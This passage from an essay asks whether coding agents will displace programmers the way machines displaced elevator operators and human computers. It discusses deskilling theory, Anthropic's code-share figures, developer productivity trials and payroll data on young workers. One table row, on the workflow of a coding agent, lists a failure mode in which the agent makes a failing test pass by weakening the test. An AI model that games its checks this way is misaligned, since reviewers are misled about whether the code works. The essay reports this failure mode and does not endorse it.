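The number of elevator operators followed the curve in the model's table quite well, though for a different reason. Automatic elevators existed by 1900, when the census counted 13,000 operators, but passengers took about fifty years to feel comfortable riding without an operator. Meanwhile cities put up more tall buildings, and the number of operators grew to 97,000 in 1950. It then fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. Cheaper elevators had not brought in the extra passengers who would have kept operators employed, and passengers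 could do the whole job themselves by pressing a button.

Bessen says that an airline kiosk does not count as automation because it moves the ticket agent's work to the traveller. By that test the elevator is a mixed case, since the machine levels the car and opens the doors but the passenger chooses the floor. Telephone callers likewise took on part of the operator's work when they dialled numbers themselves.

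The census counts don't cover elevator operators' pay, and nobody seems to have followed individual operators to their next jobs. The decline took at least twenty years, so some could have stayed until they retired, while young people looking for the work would have found less of it every year. The machine was already called an "elevator", so "operator" remained the worker's name until the occupation was too small for the census to list.

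### The deskilling thesis

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that employers use machines and management methods to take the thinking out of a job. They give the planning to a few people in an office and hire cheaper, more replaceable workers to carry it out. He called one of the motives the Babbage principle, after Charles Babbage's observation that dividing a job lets an employer pay for each skill only where the work needs it.

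Employers can save money by dividing a job according to the skill each part needs. Suppose a job takes 40 hours, of which 10 need a skill that costs $40 an hour and 30 need one that costs $20. An employer who hires one person able to do everything pays $1,600, while one who divides the work pays $400 plus $600, or $1,000. Langley's decision to take calculating away from its engineers and give it to lower-paid women fits this principle. Braverman used numerical control as an example because it moved the machinist's decisions to a programmer.

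The sociologist Philip Kraft applied the argument to software in *Programmers and Managers* (1977). He described managers dividing software work into systems analysis, programming and coding, with most of the thinking left to the analysts. He saw the same purpose in structured programming, a method of building programs from a few standard patterns. Programmers defended it because it made code easier to follow, but Kraft thought managers liked it because it also made programmers easier to supervise and replace.

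The argument explains why some employers buy the machines they do, but it is much less successful as a forecast of what happens to skill. Kuttner and Fallows made this objection in letters to the New York Review of Books about *Forces of Production*. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but doubted its suggestion that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. Kuttner, who ran a toolmaking firm in Michigan, called numerical control "the opposite of deskilling". He accepted that aerospace companies separated programming from cutting, but said they had fewer than 10 per cent of the machines and most of the machines were in small workshops. Kuttner had a business interest in the machines, but his point about where they were is a factual one, and it matters because a small shop has less to gain from a separate programming office.

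Autor and Thompson found that some occupations needed less expertise after losing tasks to machines and others needed more, so deskilling was not universal. Bessen found that the share of workers with four years of college rose faster in occupations that used computers more, even where the job did not require a degree. Pay rose too, so employers probably weren't just choosing from a glut of graduates. He also found larger pay gaps within those occupations, which suggests that some workers learned the new skills and others did not. Both studies begin in 1980, so they don't show whether Braverman and Kraft, who wrote before then, were right about earlier decades.

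Kraft's thesis fits programmers less well than it fits most workers. Hardly any employers had separate coders in the 1950s, and the planning that he expected managers to take away stayed mostly with the people who wrote the code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' current split between developers and programmers is closer to what he described, but only the developers, who do most of the planning, have grown in number.

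## How AI agents write code and what is left to people

At the companies that use coding agents most, the agents write most of the code, and people spend more of their time deciding what it should do and checking the result. This is nearly the opposite of what Philip Kraft expected, which was that managers would take the planning of software away from the people who wrote the code.

### One job, from request to review

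A coding agent consists of a language model, trained on huge amounts of text and code to produce more of both, and an ordinary program, often called a harness. When the model outputs a command such as "open this file" or "run the tests", the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then produces its next command, and this repeats until it produces a final message or somebody stops it.

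Suppose a library in New York is fining borrowers who return their books on time. A programmer types: "We're charging a day's fine to people who return books on the evening of the due date. Find out why and fix it."

The agent searches the library's program for the function that works out fines. The program records every return in UTC, the international standard time, which in winter is five hours ahead of New York. A book that comes back at 9 p.m. on 10 February therefore has a return time of 2 a.m. on 11 February, and the function treats it as a day late. The agent proposes to write a test that reproduces the mistake, then convert each time to New York time before comparing the dates. The programmer reads this plan and approves it. The line at fault is

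`late = returned.date() > due_date`

and the agent changes it to

`late = returned.astimezone(NEW_YORK).date() > due_date`

The new test passes, but an older test now fails. The library's oldest records give only the date of a return, which the program stores as midnight with no time zone. The server treats this midnight as UTC, so the new line moves it back to 7 p.m. on the previous day, and the program charges no fine for a book that was a day late. The agent reads the error, changes the line to convert only times with a recorded time zone, and runs the tests again, and they all pass. The agent writes a summary, and a second programmer compares the old lines with the new ones before the change goes live.

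The agent wrote all the code and corrected its own mistake. But somebody at the library still has to decide whether to refund the borrowers the library has already fined, and whether a book left in the drop box at 11 p.m. counts as returned then or when staff empty the box the next morning.

| Step | Who usually does it in late 2026 | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A person | It leaves out a rule that everyone in the office takes for granted |
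| Plan | The agent drafts it and a person approves or changes it | The agent treats a symptom and misses the cause |
| Edits | The agent | The agent changes more than it needs to, or repeats code that already exists |
| Tests | The agent writes and runs them | The tests contain the same wrong assumption as the code |
| Corrections | The agent, with help from a person if it gets stuck | The agent makes a failing test pass by weakening the test |
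| Review | A person, increasingly with help from another agent | The reviewer approves a long change without reading it closely |

The best evidence on how people and agents divide the work is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. In the library example, a programmer who remembered the old records could have mentioned them in the request and saved the agent a failed attempt.

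The sessions came from about 235,000 people, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The analysis covers only interactive sessions, not agents that people start and leave to run, so it probably overstates the share of decisions people make.

### Where agents still fail

OpenAI's researchers also leave much of their coding to agents, often several at a time. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

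The agents do less well without direction. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. But they failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model for users.

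These results are compatible with the announcement about the research intern. A researcher who corrects an agent twice in an afternoon can get a result that the agent would have missed alone. A system that can do some tasks lasting several days may still fail at many shorter ones, because the kind of task evidently matters as well as its length.

Agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents, about what a typical American software developer earns in two months. Their agents presumably do far more in a day than one developer could, so the cost of each task may still be low.

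Any list of AI agents' failures soon goes out of date. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this task length used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. At the older pace it would be about 3.3 times as long after a year, and at the newer pace about eight times as long.

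Planning is changing too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The division of work between people and Claude in Anthropic's 400,000 sessions therefore describes how people used the tool at the time, and it could change.

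### How much of the code AI writes

Published figures on AI's share of the code count different things, so they are easy to misread.

| Organisation or group | Date | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Code added to the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | The same | More than 80% |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | AI research and development work that Claude led | 26% |
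| Anthropic | September 2026 | "Contributions" to the company's code that Claude wrote | More than 90% |
| Production codebases in general | Early 2026 | AI-generated code | 26.9% |
| Public projects on GitHub | Mid-2026 | Saved changes made with Claude Code | 4.5% |

The figures for 2025 and May 2026 come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The September figure comes from the document Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also does not give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without further human work.

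Anthropic also reported that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If this figure and Claude's reported share of "more than 90 per cent" both count lines of code, and Claude wrote exactly 90 per cent, people would still be writing more than four times as much code as in 2024. That would be odd, because Anthropic describes its engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. For people to write no more than they did in 2024, Claude's share would have to be at least 98 per cent, which is consistent with "more than 90 per cent". The two figures may also count different things.

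*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimated how much of the company's AI research and development Claude led under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and Claude's estimated share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. If a person chooses an experiment and Claude writes all the code for it, the code counts towards the 90 per cent figure, but a person still leads the project. The 26 per cent figure is more informative about the future of programmers because it is closer to measuring who does the planning.

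Anthropic is a poor guide to other employers, since it makes the tool and has strong reason to use it. For production codebases more generally, *METR Redesigns Its AI Productivity Study* (2026), a short blog post, gives 26.9 per cent, which is presumably the share of code that AI generated rather than the share of codebases that contain any. Most programmers already use AI coding tools. The software-measurement company DX surveyed 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies and found that 92.6 per cent used one at least once a month. That group includes programmers who ask for one suggestion a month as well as those who haven't typed a line since the previous autumn.

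GitHub is a site where many programmers store and share code. The 4.5 per cent figure covers only one company's agent, so it understates the share for all agents combined. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

### What the extra code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

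A simple model of this kind shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a researcher's output depends on code and on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and let *a* be the weight of code:

`output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)`

If the amount of other work stays the same, output grows as follows.

| Weight of code (*a*) | 8 times as much code | 45 times as much code |
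|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.33 | 2.0 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |

Anthropic's own estimate is lower than most of these. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If code has a weight of one third, writing 45 times as much code would make research less than twice as fast only if fewer than 18 in every 100 new lines are worth as much as a line from 2024.

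A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that an engineer whose code was 90 per cent AI-written would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort. A researcher who would once have looked at a table of results may now ask for an interactive chart, use it for ten minutes and never open it again. The chart may be useful, but its 500 lines of code are worth less than 500 lines of the program that trains the model.

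Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53. They estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. They also thought that AI had made them about 50 per cent more productive, but other programmers have badly misjudged AI's effect on their productivity.

### Controlled trials in 2025 and 2026

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own work on large open-source projects. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Most of those who used AI worked with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

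These developers knew their projects very well, so an assistant had less to tell them. They also accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and had to read the rest before rejecting them. Trials with other developers gave better results. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large American manufacturer, and found that those with an AI assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks. Less experienced developers gained more. But programmers can complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, so METR measured the time each task took.

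METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. With AI, tasks took those ten about 18 per cent less time and the new recruits about 4 per cent less. Both estimates were very uncertain, but some people reported the first as a finding that AI raises productivity by 18 per cent, an error that the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects.

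A more basic problem than the trial's size was that many developers no longer wanted to do any of their work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who took part (METR, 2026). It could not reliably measure how long a task took when a developer had several agents working at once. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

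*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a time saving of 6 per cent across the whole sample, 12 per cent on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. If the developers held back tasks of the kind that gained 12 per cent, the 6 per cent estimate is too low.

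The evidence showed a clear slowdown in early 2025 and an uncertain speed-up by the end of that year. Neither trial tested the agents of late 2026. A randomised trial needs people who will do some of their work without AI, and they become harder to find as the tools become more useful.

### The burden of review

Code that an agent writes in minutes can take a person much longer to check. In 2025, Faros AI, a company that analyses software teams, studied records of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Developers on the teams that used AI most completed 21 per cent more tasks and merged 98 per cent more *pull requests*, which are sets of changes submitted for review. Review time rose by 91 per cent. These teams may have differed in other ways, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. Still, merged pull requests increased far more than completed tasks, which is a good reason not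 to judge programmers' output by the amount of code.

Google's DORA research programme found in 2025 that organisations using more AI delivered software faster but had less stable systems. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's report on *When AI builds itself*.

The increase in code at Anthropic illustrates the problem. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent an eight-hour day writing code. If she now spent eight hours reviewing 45 times as much, she would have less than 11 minutes for each day's worth of her 2024 code. Nobody can check code thoroughly at that speed, so either much of the new code does not need careful checking, or people are checking it less thoroughly, or machines are doing some of the checking.

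AI agents do some code review. Montoro lists it among the tasks that Anthropic's filing attributes to Claude. However, two copies of a model may make the same mistake. A second agent can find the time-zone error in the library's program, but both agents may assume that a book left in the drop box at 11 p.m. counts as returned at that time.

Some of the Anthropic staff interviewed in 2025 worried about their ability to review code. They had learned the skills they needed to supervise Claude by writing code themselves, and they were now writing less of it. This matters most for people early in their careers, who have not yet learned those skills.

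### Young workers on the payroll

Employers may be hiring fewer of those people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) study records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

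Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10 per cent. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). That gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

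Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 per cent in the two most exposed groups, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. Employers hired fewer young workers but did not dismiss them more often than before. Dial telephones had mostly hurt the existing operators, but here the newcomers have done worse.

The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Where people mostly use it to help them do the task themselves, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge that people learn from textbooks than knowledge they gain through practice, which would explain why recent graduates have fared worst. In an earlier version of the study, from August 2025, they also analysed software developers separately and found that by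 July 2025 the number aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 per cent below its late 2022 peak.

### Other explanations for the fall in hiring

It is much less certain that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose steeply from March 2022, and technology companies had hired far more people than usual during the pandemic. From 2022, American companies also had to spread the tax deduction for software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive in the short run.

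Job advertisements fit these explanations well. American advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022 at more than twice their pre-pandemic level. They started falling that spring, months before ChatGPT appeared, and by mid-2025 were about a third below the pre-pandemic level. Advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring, though, and AI may have made them a worse one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Wiles and Horton's finding that AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

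Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms in the data since January 2018. The table gives the difference between the two groups in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 among workers aged 22 to 25.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
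| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity of the occupation to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, but adjusting for education halves the gap. After either of the last two adjustments, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero. The economists suggest that AI may have reduced the demand for graduates by taking over the kind of work they learn to do, or that something else may have reduced it. The data are not enough to tell which is right.

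The pattern also holds without technology firms and computer occupations, so over-hiring by technology companies can't explain the whole gap. But it could still explain much of the fall among young software developers, since this test leaves them out.

Another reason for caution is that employment in the more exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the new results, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, mostly because of differences in education, health care and public administration. They describe their findings as early indicators, not an estimate of AI's effect.

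The dates suggest that coding agents had little to do with most of the gap. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and the shortfall was already 15 per cent by that July, before eventually reaching 19 per cent. If AI caused the earlier part, it did so mainly through chatbots and tools that suggested code for people to copy. The gap widened further as agents spread, but that is weak evidence that agents were responsible, because the gap had been growing for years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now updates the main results, so later data may show whether the gap grows faster as agents improve.

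### Titles for people and titles for products

Employers have begun to change some job titles, though far more slowly than the work has changed. Boris Cherny predicted that "builder" would replace "software engineer", and at least one company had already chosen the word for a job title. At the end of 2025 LinkedIn announced that it would replace its training scheme for associate product managers with one for "associate product builders", who would learn to code and design as well as manage a product. The scheme merges jobs that LinkedIn had kept separate, on the assumption that one person with AI tools can do parts of all of them.

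OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their engineers and researchers "members of technical staff", but this title is not a response to AI, since Bell Labs used it decades before either company existed. Anthropic still calls the people who direct and review Claude's work "engineers".

The makers of AI products have been quicker to borrow programmers' titles.

| Year | Product | Title or description from its maker |
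|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GitHub Copilot | "AI pair programmer" |
| 2023 | DeepSeek Coder | "Coder", as part of the name |
| 2024 | Devin, from the company Cognition | "AI software engineer" |
| 2024 | Amazon Q Developer | "Developer", as part of the name |
| 2025 | OpenAI's Operator, which used websites on a person's behalf | "Operator" |
| 2026 | OpenAI's research system | "Automated research intern" |

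In pair programming, two people share a computer, and one checks the code while the other types it. GitHub described the machine as filling one of these two roles. The six women who set up ENIAC had the title "operator," and Grace Hopper hoped to replace the "coder" with a computer.

Most of the descriptions need "AI" or "automated" to show that they refer to a machine, just as "computer" needed "automatic" in George Stibitz's 1946 lecture. Writers may also be starting to add a word when they mean people, though the only evidence here is one caption in The Decoder, which uses the phrase "purely human programming" for a diagram of AI's progress.

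"Programmer" on its own still nearly always means a person. The machine is usually called an "agent", and that word may turn out to matter as much as any of the titles in the table, because if people are content with it, they do not need to call the machine a programmer.

Nobody seems to have counted how often writers use "programmer" for a machine. Searching for "AI programmer" would not give a reliable count, because the phrase can mean a machine that programs or a person who programs AI systems. "AI engineer" usually means a person, but Cognition uses "AI software engineer" for a machine. A reliable count would require reading the sentences one by one, as dictionary editors did for "computer".

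## Does the precedent apply to programmers?

"Programmer" still nearly always means a person, but Bonneville thinks that is starting to change. He argues that "computer" always described an activity rather than the people who happened to perform it, so the word passed to machines once they could do the work. "Programmer" is also a verb with "-er" on the end, and he expects the same to happen to it because "nouns go wherever the work goes". The women at Langley stayed ahead of the machine by moving from computing to programming, but he writes that machines can now program too.

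Bonneville is a working programmer who has watched a machine do in a minute work he could have billed a morning for. His essay mostly describes a feeling, but his conclusion depends on four claims.

- A title that English makes from a verb belongs to whatever does the activity.
- Machines are taking over the writing of code as they took over arithmetic.
- Writing code is most of what programmers do.
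- The job that programmers might move up to is open to machines too.

He argues for the claim about titles and supports the one about code from his own experience. His argument also assumes that programmers mostly write code, which he never says. If they don't, a machine that writes code isn't yet doing the programming. He doesn't say what job comes above programming, either. If people can hold that job, "programmer" could come to mean the machine while the programmers moved up, as Dorothy Vaughan did.

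### Whether a title follows the work

Nineteenth-century sellers called calculating discs "computers" when people still did nearly all the calculating, although Bonneville says the word meant only a person for about three hundred years. Weavers kept their title when power looms took over most of their work, and French speakers gave the electronic machine a new name. English speakers sometimes give a job title to a machine, but they don't have to.

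A job title can also stay in use while its meaning changes. O'Reilly quotes Chip Huyen, who wrote a book on building software with AI, comparing programming to writing. When few people were literate, putting words on paper by hand counted as intellectual work, and people took pride in their calligraphy. Today "writing" usually means arranging ideas for a reader. Huyen expects "programming" to come to mean arranging ideas into programs, whoever or whatever produces the code.

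Daston observes that reading and writing have flourished through every change of medium from printing onwards, while calculation has almost ceased to count as an intellectual activity. One reason may be that the more demanding work already had a name, mathematics, so "calculation" came to mean only the part that machines could do.

Programming resembles calculation in that its more demanding parts already have other names, such as design, architecture and product management. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, by a computer science teacher, guesses that "architect" will be the next title, and points out that American statisticians added a category for database architects in 2018. If the demanding work goes by such names, "programming" could shrink to mean producing code, and people would more easily call a machine a programmer. Bonneville could then be right about the word, even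 though titles don't always follow the work. What happens to programmers themselves depends more on what machines can do than on what the word means.

### Whether code is like arithmetic

Human computers followed a plan that set out the steps, and electronic computers carried out much the same steps faster. The Nautical Almanac could find mistakes by comparing two sets of figures, because correct sets had to agree. Programmers work from much looser requests. Many different programs can satisfy the same request, and two correct ones may not share a line. This is the best reason to doubt that machines can take over code as completely as they took over arithmetic.

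Tests remove much of that doubt. The journalist Clive Thompson interviewed more than seventy developers for the New York Times Magazine. One of them, Willison (2026), quotes the article's explanation that developers let agents work on code, despite AI's habit of making things up, because they can have the agents test whether the code works.

Willison also quotes Paul Dix, a co-founder of the database company InfluxData, on a program that AI translated from one programming language to another. The AI wrote a million lines and refined them over a couple of months, and the result now runs on millions of developers' machines. Some people discount this because the AI could compare its version with the original, much as the almanac's comparer checked one set of figures against another. Dix thinks they underrate it, and that AI can produce very complex software for anyone who can build a way of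 checking it and give proper direction. If he is right, how far machines can take over code depends on how much of it people can describe precisely enough to check.

Large, old systems are the hardest for AI to handle. Boris Cherny, who considers coding solved for his own small and fairly new programs, told Platformer that the models still make mistakes in the huge codebases of customers such as NASA. Ray Myers, chief architect at a company that makes coding agents, asked in a 2025 talk whether AI could replace the software on even one mainframe. According to the conference site AI Engineer, he was answering a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might write essentially all code within twelve months. Amodei was nearly right about Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the new code by May 2026, but wrong about the industry, where AI generated roughly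 a quarter of production code early that year.

Even programmers who dislike the tools concede how good they are. Lawson (2026), in *We mourn our craft*, says that AI can write better code than he or his readers can, and tells anyone who disagrees to wait six months. In the same month, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, reported that software engineers at major technology companies said they had stopped writing code. At those companies, Bonneville's comparison with arithmetic fits well.

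### How much of programming is writing code

Turing's human computer had no authority to deviate from the rules, whereas a programmer helps to decide what the rules should be. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* distinguishes the chore of writing code from the mission of deciding exactly what a program should do and answering for it. It argues that every tool since COBOL has taken over a chore and left the mission alone. The author's favourite example is the Programmer's Apprentice, a project that Charles Rich and Richard Waters began at MIT in the 1970s. They designed it to handle the details while a person made the higher-level connections and checked its work, and he works with AI in almost exactly this way today.

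Cherny estimates that typing code used to take up perhaps half of his day, and he spent the rest talking to users, thinking up ideas, debugging and planning. A machine that did only the typing could at most have doubled his output. But agents now also debug and plan, as the one in the library example did, so they have taken over some of the other half.

The same thing is happening to the mission. The "no more programmers" post says the most valuable thing its author's AI assistant does is to stop and make him state his assumptions before it builds anything. The post takes this as proof that specifying is the real work, and adds that no earlier tool made specifying easier. But by the post's own account, the AI assistant does make it easier.

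The contrast between obedient computers and programmers who make decisions is also too sharp, because many human computers used judgement. W. F. Doaken planned the Moon transit by himself, and the women at Langley organised their own calculations and filled gaps in the data. The occupation still disappeared once machines did the arithmetic, and decisions about data and methods went to engineers, mathematicians and programmers, a few of whom had been computers. Programmers' judgement could likewise become part of other people's jobs.

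### The next job up

Vaughan could move into programming because the 1950s machines that took over her old work needed programs, which only people could write. Coding agents also create work, because somebody has to specify the task, direct the agent and review the result. But agents already do part of this work by drafting plans and reviewing each other's code, and Cherny expects that people will soon talk to an agent that directs the agents writing the code.

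A job that looks safe from AI can quickly become less safe. The New Stack's *Coding Sucks Anyway* (2023) reports on a talk that February by Matt Welsh, a computer scientist who had taught at Harvard and managed engineers at Google. He saw two roles on software teams as relatively safe, product manager and code reviewer. The product manager would describe in English what the software should do, AI would write the code within seconds, and people who could program would check it. By 2026, agents were doing some of the reviewing. The part left to people did not appeal to everyone. Lawson compares the programmer's new role to that of an airport security officer, looking for anything dangerous the AI might have smuggled in.

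Programmers start from a better position than the human computers did. The six women who set up ENIAC had to learn a new occupation from wiring diagrams. Most programmers already plan and review, and can take on more of both without changing employer. Their experience also helps them use AI tools. O'Reilly cites what Addy Osmani, who works on Google's Chrome browser, calls the "70% problem": people who can't program use AI to produce an impressive demonstration, then get stuck on the last 30 per cent because they don't know enough to debug it.

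Osmani was writing before agents worked well, so beginners can probably get further now. Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions found that knowing the subject still helps, but a librarian may know more about a library's fines than a programmer does.

So programmers have other work to move into, but they can't tell how long it will last. Vaughan programmed until she retired in 1971, and many of the women who followed her at Langley and JPL programmed for decades. A programmer who becomes a full-time reviewer of AI code in 2026 can't count on doing that job for nearly as long.

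### Tasks people might keep

People may keep some tasks even after machines can do them, because somebody must have the authority to decide or must answer for the result, but that person need not be a programmer.

| Task | Why people might keep it | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a program is for | It affects how an organisation spends money and treats people | Owners and managers |
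| Specifying the details | Some of the facts are only in people's heads | Whoever knows the work, with an agent asking questions |
| Reviewing the code | Two copies of a model may make the same mistake | Programmers |
| Approving a release | Customers and courts want somebody to hold responsible | Programmers or managers |

Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, gives a good reason why people will keep specifying the details. He points out that employees know a great deal that nobody has written down, such as that a team changed its strategy in a meeting that just ended (O'Reilly, *The world needs more software engineers*, 2026). He compares an agent to an expert who joined the company a second ago. But companies can write more down, and those that want to use agents have a strong reason to.

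Responsibility is a stronger reason to keep people involved. DeLong notes that today's developer has to answer for whatever goes wrong, although software has become harder to verify. But it may be enough for the law or the customer if someone who isn't a programmer answers for it, such as a finance director who uses an AI agent. O'Reilly quotes researchers who propose technical systems for tying an agent to its user, so that a person is accountable if the agent breaks the law.

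People may want a human to do a task for a time because they don't yet trust a machine with it, but that may not create many jobs. John Glenn wanted Katherine Johnson to check the machine's figures, and she did it alone in a day and a half. Elevator passengers wanted an operator for about fifty years before they accepted riding without one.

If every change to a program needed a person's approval, companies would employ far more people to review code than Glenn's check required. That rule would be very hard to follow at a company like Anthropic, where engineers now contribute many times as much code as they did in 2024. Companies are more likely to make one person responsible for a whole system than to have people approve every line.

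### Three views of what comes next

Tim O'Reilly thinks programming will change form and grow. He points out that computer makers once employed engineers to write drivers, the programs that let a computer work with a particular printer or modem. Windows took over most of that work, yet the number of programmers rose, because more people bought software as it got cheaper. In an early 2025 essay, he supposes that AI makes programmers ten times as productive while the opportunities to use software grow twentyfold. The world would then need twice as many programmers.

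In the employment model described earlier, if software became ten times cheaper and people bought twenty times as much, the demand elasticity would be about 1.3. Any elasticity above 1 would increase the number of programmers, as long as people still did a tenth of the work. But the twentyfold increase is O'Reilly's supposition.

By April 2026 O'Reilly had become more cautious about the evidence. He still agreed with Levie that cheaper software would let companies take on projects in marketing, law and accounting that they previously couldn't justify. But he also wrote that entry-level software work was really changing, faster than in most earlier transitions, and that the effect on total employment could be negative, neutral or positive. Belshaw, in *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario*, quotes a statement from O'Reilly's company that it doesn't believe in predicting the future,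 and offers two competing scenarios for AI instead.

Welsh forecast the opposite, that AI systems trained by people would write most software. In January 2023 he described programmers as dinosaurs waiting for the meteor, according to Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*. In his talk a month later, he predicted that within three years a programmer could type a few lines at the top of a file and have GitHub Copilot write the rest.

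He was right about that, but wrong if he meant, as The New Stack understood him, that the occupation would end on the same schedule. Welsh had a commercial interest, since he had founded a company to replace ordinary programming with language models, but he has kept to his view since. In 2025, by then at the software company Palantir, he compared using AI to asking someone to pick up a grapefruit at the shop, which nobody explains step by step. He told Communications of the ACM that people were beginning to deal with "an intelligence that does not need to be programmed".

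Part of this disagreement is over what counts as programming. O'Reilly calls it "the way that humans get computers to do our bidding". By that definition, asking an AI to buy a grapefruit is programming, and programming can't end while people use computers. Welsh thinks that giving an intelligent machine a goal isn't programming. Both expect people to say what they want in ordinary language and machines to do the rest.

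They differ more seriously over how many people will earn a living that way. Cherny told Platformer there would be "100 times more engineers", if the word covers everyone who writes code or uses agents to write it. The United States has about 1.8 million programmers and developers, and 100 times that is 180 million, more than the whole American workforce. He must be counting nearly everybody who asks an agent for a program. Programming would then be like typing, which most office workers do but few do for a living.

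De Mol and Bullynck doubt that a new technique neatly removes one phase of the work. They compare Grace Hopper's promise to replace the coder with recent promises that ChatGPT and similar systems will make programmers obsolete. They accept that machines are automating parts of programming and may change who does what, but they argue that people mostly adopt new techniques to help with the tasks they already have. They also distrust memorable job titles like "prompt engineer" as much as they distrust "coder".

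Cooper revives Hopper's distinction in *These are the days of miracle and wonder*, arguing that the agent now has the coder's role and the software engineer who works with it has the programmer's. Cooper has better grounds than Hopper did, because agents now do nearly all the coding on some teams. Cherny told Platformer that Claude Code had written all of its own code for more than six months.

In other respects De Mol and Bullynck look right. Agents also took over parts of planning and testing, and people got more reviewing to do. The boundaries between jobs have moved too. On Cherny's team the designer, the product manager and a manager who hadn't coded for fifteen years all write code with Claude. D. Richard Hipp, who created the database SQLite, sees a smaller change. In an account Willison quotes, Hipp says a short SQL specification could do what companies had paid COBOL programmers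 to do, but the programmers stayed and the job "changed a little bit".

### Scale and speed

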